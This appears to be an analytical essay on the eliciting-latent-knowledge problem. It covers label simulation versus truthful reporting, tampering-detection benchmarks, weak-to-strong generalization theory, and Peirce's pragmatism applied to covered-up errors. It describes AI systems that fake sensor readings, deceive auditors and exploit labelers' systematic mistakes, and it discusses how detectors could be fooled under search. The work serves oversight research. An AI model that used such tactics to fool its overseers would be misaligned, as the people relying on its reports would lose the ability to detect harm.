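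The training data contains 5,000 simple, trusted programs whose measurements are always right and 20,000 untrusted programs that are more complicated. About 10% of the untrusted programs are fake positives and 40% are real positives. The starting model can accurately predict the measurements, including the false ones, so the benchmark meets an important condition for testing label simulation. If engineers train on all the measurements, the model may learn to predict them and never report the theft. If they train only on the trusted programs, predicting the measurements and predicting the truth fit the data equally well.

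ACE trained on the trusted measurements and then received the untrusted programs without their measurements. When the two classifiers disagreed, the engineers had to decide which one to believe. Tampering can make a missing diamond look present, but a diamond that is present almost never looks missing, so they should believe the classifier that outputs "gone." A vault owner could use the same rule, provided that thieves never fake the diamond's absence.

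Daniels and colleagues measured how often each method gave a real positive a higher score than a fake one. A probe for evidence of tampering did best, scoring 0.985 on the vault programs. ACE came within 0.01 of that. The benchmark also contains stories about an AI system that must meet a profit target and may deceive the auditors. The tampering probe scored 0.961 on these, and ACE scored lower but well above the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues had earlier reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same type of probe. Daniels and colleagues aren't sure why their results were higher, and they warn against comparing the two sets directly.

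Unlike ACE, the methods designed for the benchmark can make use of several measurements. In about 15% of the untrusted vault programs, some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't, which may mean that somebody tried to tamper and failed. An AI that never made a failed attempt would leave no such signs. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE might be useful against such an AI.

These results are encouraging because the models had a clear opportunity to follow the measurements, and the best methods mostly avoided doing so. But ACE assumes that the two concepts disagree in at least a set share of the new cases. In the tampering test, that share was 10%, close to the actual rate of fake positives. Under the x-ray labels in the vault example, only 2 of 1,000 cases were wrong. At the same 10% setting, ACE would train its classifiers to disagree on 100 cases, and at least 98 of those disagreements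 would be unrelated to the thefts. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the right share from unlabeled data, but they used the correct answers to help choose its threshold. They also found that classifiers can learn to disagree about irrelevant features.

A score of 0.985 is also less reassuring when a search chooses the plans. It means an average of 15 out of every 1,000 fake positives outrank a randomly chosen real one, and a search for the highest score could well select one of those 15. The benchmark doesn't test this, because people wrote the tampering templates and no AI searched for plans that would fool the detector.

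### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it often got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

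They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A perfect label simulator would score 0, because it would repeat every mistake the supervisor made. A student that performed as well as if it had been trained on correct labels would score 1.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied its labels. An extra training term that rewarded confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse when the models predicted which chatbot replies people would prefer, and no method worked well in every setting. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

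Recovering half the gap shows that the student didn't reproduce all of its supervisor's answers, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the student copied. Suppose that, out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 400 wrong, its student gets 250 wrong, and a student trained on correct labels gets 100 wrong. The supervisor's student has recovered half the gap. All 250 of its mistakes may be copied from the supervisor. Or its mistakes may be unrelated to the supervisor's, in which case it would get wrong about 100 of the 400 questions the supervisor got wrong, and about 150 of the other 600. The student's score is the same in both cases, although it has learned a lot about its supervisor in the first and nothing about it in the second.

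The supervisor's mistakes were systematic, since they depended on the question, but it is less clear whether the student could easily predict them. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong model may have learned nothing that would help it imitate a small model, but will probably have learned a great deal about people. They therefore warn that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiment than when people supervise a strong model, which is the case that worries them.

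Recent theory makes this warning more precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that learn in a linear way and are scored by squared error. Let *f* be the truth and *e* the supervisor's error, so the labels are *f* + *e*. In their main case, the student can represent only some functions, and training finds the representable function closest to the labels. With unlimited unlabeled data, the student's mean squared error is

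‖*Qf*‖² + ‖*Pe*‖².

*Qf* is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, and *Pe* is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error because it can't represent it.

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error can be either 3 or 6. These numbers result if, for example, ‖*Qf*‖² is 2 and the supervisor's error consists of a large pattern that contributes 4 and a small one that contributes 1. A student that can represent only the small pattern then has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than its supervisor's, while one that can represent only the large pattern has a higher error of 2 + 4 = 6.

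A very capable student might represent the whole truth and all of the supervisor's mistakes. *Qf* would then be zero, *Pe* would equal *e*, and the student's error would be 5, the same as the supervisor's. This student is a simple mathematical version of the label simulator. The result suggests that Burns and colleagues may have found such large improvements partly because their students could not easily represent the supervisor's mistakes. If so, the improvements could shrink as students become better at modeling their supervisors. Large networks don't learn linearly, so the formula doesn't predict when this would happen.

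The formula describes a student trained to completion on its labels, but real training often stops sooner. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the usual explanations of why a student outperforms its supervisor, along with greater capacity and stronger regularization. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies early stopping in a simple kind of network, where engineers try to stop training before the student imitates too many mistakes. This works if the student learns the truth before the errors, but it would fail if the label simulator were easier to learn than the truth, as ARC fears would happen with a very large predictor.

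The type of error also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines when a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. If the teacher's errors come mostly from variance, meaning accidents of the particular data it learned from, a well-tuned student can always improve on the teacher's rate. If they come mostly from bias, a consistent tendency to err in the same way, the student can improve on it only in some settings. If the teacher is already tuned as well as possible, the student can't improve the rate. Labelers who all miss the same thefts have a bias, so the result for variance doesn't apply to them.

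Li and Cai also show that engineers may be unable to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Only the correct labels differ, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which world the engineers are in. Any method of deciding without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A modest number of correct labels can sometimes show whether the student has improved, but in the vault nobody can supply them for the cases that matter.

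Another approach is to remove wrong labels before training the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels is correct. Engineers can then train the student on the labels predicted to be correct, and repeat the process with that student as the next teacher. This should catch mistakes that leave a trace in the teacher's activity, such as a label given when the teacher was unsure. But it could not catch the last two thefts in the vault, because the labelers could not have been less sure about those than about the safe cases.

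### When people give the feedback

Human mistakes may be easier for a language model to predict than a small model's mistakes. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others as evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern in chatbots they trained on shoppers' first impressions.

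In both cases, training rewarded answers that a person liked, and some of those answers were false. This is strong evidence that models can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in human feedback, but weaker evidence that they contain a label simulator, because a chatbot can become more persuasive by learning a few habits, such as sounding confident, without predicting anyone's judgment in detail.

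### A test that would separate the two reporters

In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the answers to score the models. They could therefore show that a model outperformed the labels it was trained on, but not that it outperformed the source of the answers used for scoring. In the stories about auditors, GPT-4 supplied both the false measurements and the supposed truth, in reply to different questions. A model that scored perfectly on those stories would be simulating one set of GPT-4's answers.

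Pretraining adds another difficulty. Burns and colleagues note that their models had already been trained on a great deal of text written by competent people, which may have made good performance unusually easy to elicit. A superhuman model might have learned its most important knowledge from raw observations, without any human examples of how to put it into words.

A better test would use a simulated world whose rules appear in no text. Researchers would train a predictor to forecast what the sensors show, while a separate program recorded what actually happened. The labelers would see only some of the sensors and would make systematic mistakes. The researchers would first have to show that the predictor's internal state contained the truth, since otherwise no reporter could pass. They would also have to show that it contained enough information to predict the labelers' mistakes, because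 without that information even a bad training method might pass.

They would then train the reporter and score it only on the disagreement set. Accuracy over all cases would hide the result, because the two reporters agree about most of them. The questions should also have more than two possible answers. With only "present" and "gone", a reporter that guessed at random would match the wrong label half the time. If the diamond could be in any of ten places and the labelers always named a particular wrong one, random guesses would match them only 10% of the time, so frequent matches would be clear evidence of simulation.

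The researchers could run the test with no wrong labels in training, then with 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This would show whether training favors a truthful reporter when the labels fit a simulator of the labelers equally well, and how many predictable mistakes it takes to change the result. They could then give the labelers another sensor and train again. A reporter whose mistakes changed to match those of the new labelers would be following the regress, while one that gave the same true answers under both sets of labels would be a direct translator, at least in the cases tested.

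The most informative result would be a trend across model sizes, because larger predictors should represent both the simulated world and the labelers better. If larger models gave the true answer more often in the disagreement set, even as they got better at predicting the labelers, the optimists would have evidence that the existing experiments can't provide. If the share of true answers first rose and then fell, the early successes would have come from models that were not yet good enough at simulating their labelers. Either result would be more credible if one team developed the training method without access to the true answers, and if some of the test cases were found by searching for plans that the reporter wrongly approves.

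## Whether an error that no observation could reveal still matters

In a simulated world, a separate program can record where the diamond really is. The owner of a real vault has only observations, and each escalation gives him better ones. If he could escalate until every instrument, experiment and later discovery supported the label "present", it would no longer be obvious what someone meant by saying that the diamond was gone.

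### Truth as the end of inquiry

One answer is that it would mean nothing to say there is an error that no observation could reveal. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its possible practical effects. He applied this to the dispute between Catholics and Protestants over whether communion wine is literally blood. Both sides expect it to look, taste and behave like wine, so he thought they had nothing to disagree about. He called it "senseless jargon" to say that something with every sensible quality of wine is really blood.

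Peirce then applied the rule to truth. Scientists had measured the speed of light using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and apparatus on Earth. Their results differed at first but moved closer together as each method improved. Peirce concluded that a true opinion is one "fated to be ultimately agreed to" by everyone who investigates. By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen.

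According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Charles Sanders Peirce later relied less on fate and actual agreement in his account of truth. By 1908 he was writing about what inquiry would find if people pursued it to its end, whether or not they ever did. He considered the correspondence theory, on which a belief is true if it matches reality, nominally correct but useless, because it doesn't help anyone find out what is true.

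Let *L*\* be the answer that inquiry would finally settle on. If Peirce is right, *L*\* is true by definition, so a labeling procedure that always gave *L*\* could not be wrong, and the regress would end in principle.

But nobody can collect labels from *L*\*. Peirce hoped that enough investigation would settle each question, which doesn't mean that any one amount would settle them all. Suppose the vault's AI can choose from infinitely many tampering plans, and that the tampering in plan *k* comes to light after *k* years. People would eventually discover every theft, but labelers who wait 10 years would miss every theft from plan 11 onwards, and waiting 100 years would only move that cutoff to plan 101.

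### Three ways for an error to stay hidden

An error can escape every observation in three quite different ways:

- An unchecked error is one that people could discover but don't, such as a theft that an x-ray would expose if somebody took one.
- A covered-up error stays hidden because somebody has corrupted the means of discovering it. The tiny machines that imitate the result of any test on the vault's contents would produce errors of this kind.
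- A traceless difference would not show up in any observation by anyone, even with instruments in perfect order. If two carbon atoms of the same kind in the diamond exchanged places, no measurement could tell the result from the original arrangement.

| | Checks the labelers made | Checks they could still make | Checks anywhere with working instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked error | Support the label | Expose the error | Expose the error |
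| Covered-up error | Support the label | Support the label | Expose the error |
| Traceless difference | Support the label | Support the label | Support the label |

The owner wants the diamond because he can wear it, sell it or leave it to his children. After a theft, the thief can do those things and the owner can't, so the theft has effects even if the labelers never learn of them. Exchanging two identical atoms, by contrast, makes no difference to anyone, so the owner loses nothing if the reporter gets it wrong.

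ARC does not ask the reporter about traceless differences either. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model knows a fact, including that the fact has observable effects, that people roughly understand those effects, and that the fact matters to how well the model does its job. A traceless difference can't change any sensor reading, so training doesn't reward the predictor for representing it. The case against relying on labels depends only on errors that nobody checks for and errors that are covered up, so it would hold even if Peirce were right that traceless differences are meaningless.

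Peirce's theory allows for unchecked errors, since further investigation would correct them. It has more trouble with facts whose traces have vanished. Peirce considered lost books and buried secrets, and replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that enough investigation would not settle a clear question. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. His reply is more a hope than an argument. But the owner chooses a plan before the AI carries it out, so he can care about a death that people could observe at the time, even if all the evidence would disappear within a century.

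### When somebody deceives the investigators

Covered-up errors are the hard case, because labelers could check forever and still agree on the wrong answer. Peirce discussed a similar objection, that if truth depends on what people finally believe, a delusion everyone shared would seem to be true. He replied that human perversity might make everyone accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but that this would not make it true. If another species later arose with the ability and will to investigate, it would reach the true opinion.

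Agreement is therefore not enough unless it results from investigation, and labelers who agree because a thief controls their instruments have not met that condition.

However, Peirce was thinking of stubborn people, not of machines that fake the result of every test. If the machines in the vault kept running, the later species would examine the pedestal and find what looked like a diamond. A defender of Peirce could reply that investigators can also look outside the vault. They might find the workshop where somebody built the machines, or the real diamond in a robber's safe. To prevent discovery, the machines would have to hide all such evidence permanently, which is much harder than fooling every sensor in one room.

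The defender could also specify that only inquiry with uncorrupted instruments counts. Without that condition, a thief thorough enough to hide all the evidence would make it true that he had stolen nothing, and an AI system that aimed at truth in this sense could succeed either by guarding the diamond or by covering up its theft perfectly.

The condition rescues the theory, but it doesn't give the owner a way to get correct labels. The philosopher Hilary Putnam ran into a related problem when he defined truth as what people would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is hard to see how anyone could verify what those conditions are or whether they hold. People would have to judge either from outside all their theories, which Putnam's position ruled out, or from within their present theory, which would be circular. Similarly,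 the owner can't trust that his labelers work under ideal conditions until he knows that nobody is feeding them false readings, which is what he wanted the reporter to tell him.

Huw Price, a more recent pragmatist, keeps truth separate from justification. He argues that people who make assertions need a standard beyond sincerity and good evidence. Labelers who examine a perfect fake are sincere and have excellent evidence, so nobody could fault the label "present" by those two standards alone. Price's view therefore allows for the error that worries ARC.

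Somebody could also corrupt the investigators. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen to affect him, and decides five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. His reasoning never looks wrong to him. ARC doesn't expect a reporter to detect this. It suggests comparing this future with others that would have looked equally good to him beforehand but in which he saw different advertisements. In almost all of them he would reject the paperclip plan, which is a reason to distrust the future where he embraces it.

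This comparison can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people think clearly in only one kind of atmosphere and very slowly lose their sanity in all the others. A majority vote across possible futures would then reject the sane conclusion because it would be the unusual one. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favor conditions close to those people are adapted to. Uncorrupted inquiry is hard to define even for someone who could see the results of many different inquiries.

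### The causes behind a reassuring picture

ARC asks what caused the observations. When a camera shows people who look safe, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera is working. Christiano and colleagues list other causes that would produce the same footage. The camera might be filming a moving picture, automata built to look human, actors pretending to be happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

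In all these histories, the footage looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way, since a moving picture can show almost anything. An ordinary person looks much the same from one day to the next without any such effort. If a kidnapper replaces her with a double, the double looks like her because the kidnapper chose a good likeness.

The reporter doesn't have to explain how the kidnapper achieved the resemblance. ARC would accept the answer that it "just happened by chance", as long as the reporter doesn't claim that this is the same woman who was there yesterday. A philosopher might ask whether a perfect copy would have the same inner experience, since a difference there could leave no trace. But the example doesn't depend on that question, because the kidnapped woman is still somewhere and what happens to her matters.

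Peirce's essay conflicts with ARC's view on one point. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He argued that it would not be false to call this diamond soft, because what would have happened under other circumstances is a question of how we arrange the facts, not a question of fact. ARC's distinction depends on what would have happened, since the moving picture would have shown something else if its maker had wanted it to, even if he never did. Peirce later gave up this position and came to treat such possibilities as real, which brings him much closer to ARC.

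The predictor may not always represent the causal history that matters. To forecast false footage, it has to represent that the footage doesn't come from the room. But *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, an essay on the vault problem, describes a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera and uses the real diamond to make the picture perfect. The readings are then the same whether or not he later steals the diamond. The predictor can forecast them without computing whether he does, so its internal state may contain no answer for the reporter to translate.

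A reporter could still truthfully mention the screen, which would be enough for the owner to reject the plan. To learn what happened to the diamond, engineers might have to extract the predictor's model of the world and use it to calculate something the predictor never calculated. The essay says this should be possible, because the planned actions still contain information about the theft, but it offers no method.

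### The chair and the miasma

ARC's goal, which it calls narrow elicitation, is for the reporter to answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. Christiano and colleagues use several borderline cases to show which questions they would leave unsettled.

In one example, an AI system describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The system should say yes, because she uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks as it did before. But if someone had since swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

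Suppose someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. ARC does not insist on deciding whether it is still the same chair, but it would be false to say that nothing had happened to it. Similarly, ARC does not treat replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years as a clear case of robbery.

In another case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people asking the questions believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern people call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the ten guests one by one, the AI should not blame miasma, even though the pattern looks the same. But ARC would never count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a training method, because the idea is too vague to support unambiguous statements.

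The limits also depend on how much people expect to be able to explain. If Bob picks the number 7 at random and a tiny machine in his brain was the deciding factor, it is acceptable to explain his choice as random. If he says that Paris is the capital of France and a machine produced the words, it would be wrong to say that he answered from memory.

### Deception before the first reading

Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI system that makes a strawberry from scratch. They would keep asking where the object came from rather than require the AI to say whether it is "really" a strawberry, because it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as one. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. That early plant was undoubtedly a strawberry plant, so answers about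 everything later in the chain can be based on it.

Comparing new readings with earlier ones can't expose a deception that began before the first reading. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a flawless diamond, because he doesn't know that the real one has a tiny flaw. Anyone who compares the image with earlier footage can detect the change. But if the screen was in place when the camera recorded its first frame, there is no earlier footage of the real diamond. The essay compares this to starting inside the Matrix, the simulated world of the film, and concludes that no method could handle it even in principle.

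The difficulty affects the meaning of the labels as well as the evidence. Christiano and colleagues treat direct translation as joining two correspondences, one between the predictor's variables and reality and one between reality and people's concepts. They have no precise definition of either. If people have only ever used the word "diamond" for a picture on a screen, the part of reality that best matches their concept may be the picture. A reporter that answered "present" whenever the picture showed a diamond would then arguably be translating correctly. Searching for the normal reason the diamond appears on camera would fail too, because the screen would be that reason.

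The owner of one vault is rarely in such a bad position. He has seen diamonds in shops and watched cameras work in other rooms, so he knows what it would mean for a screen to block the camera in his vault. That experience gives the word "diamond" its meaning even though he has no trustworthy footage of his own diamond. A predictor trained on footage from many places could also represent the difference between a blocked camera and a clear one.

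People can also still take trustworthy readings of most things before they hand control to a very capable AI system. They can't do this for anything they first observe through instruments that such a system has built. If an AI discovers a new material and designs the only sensors that can detect it, the AI's owners have no earlier reading to compare with the sensors' output.
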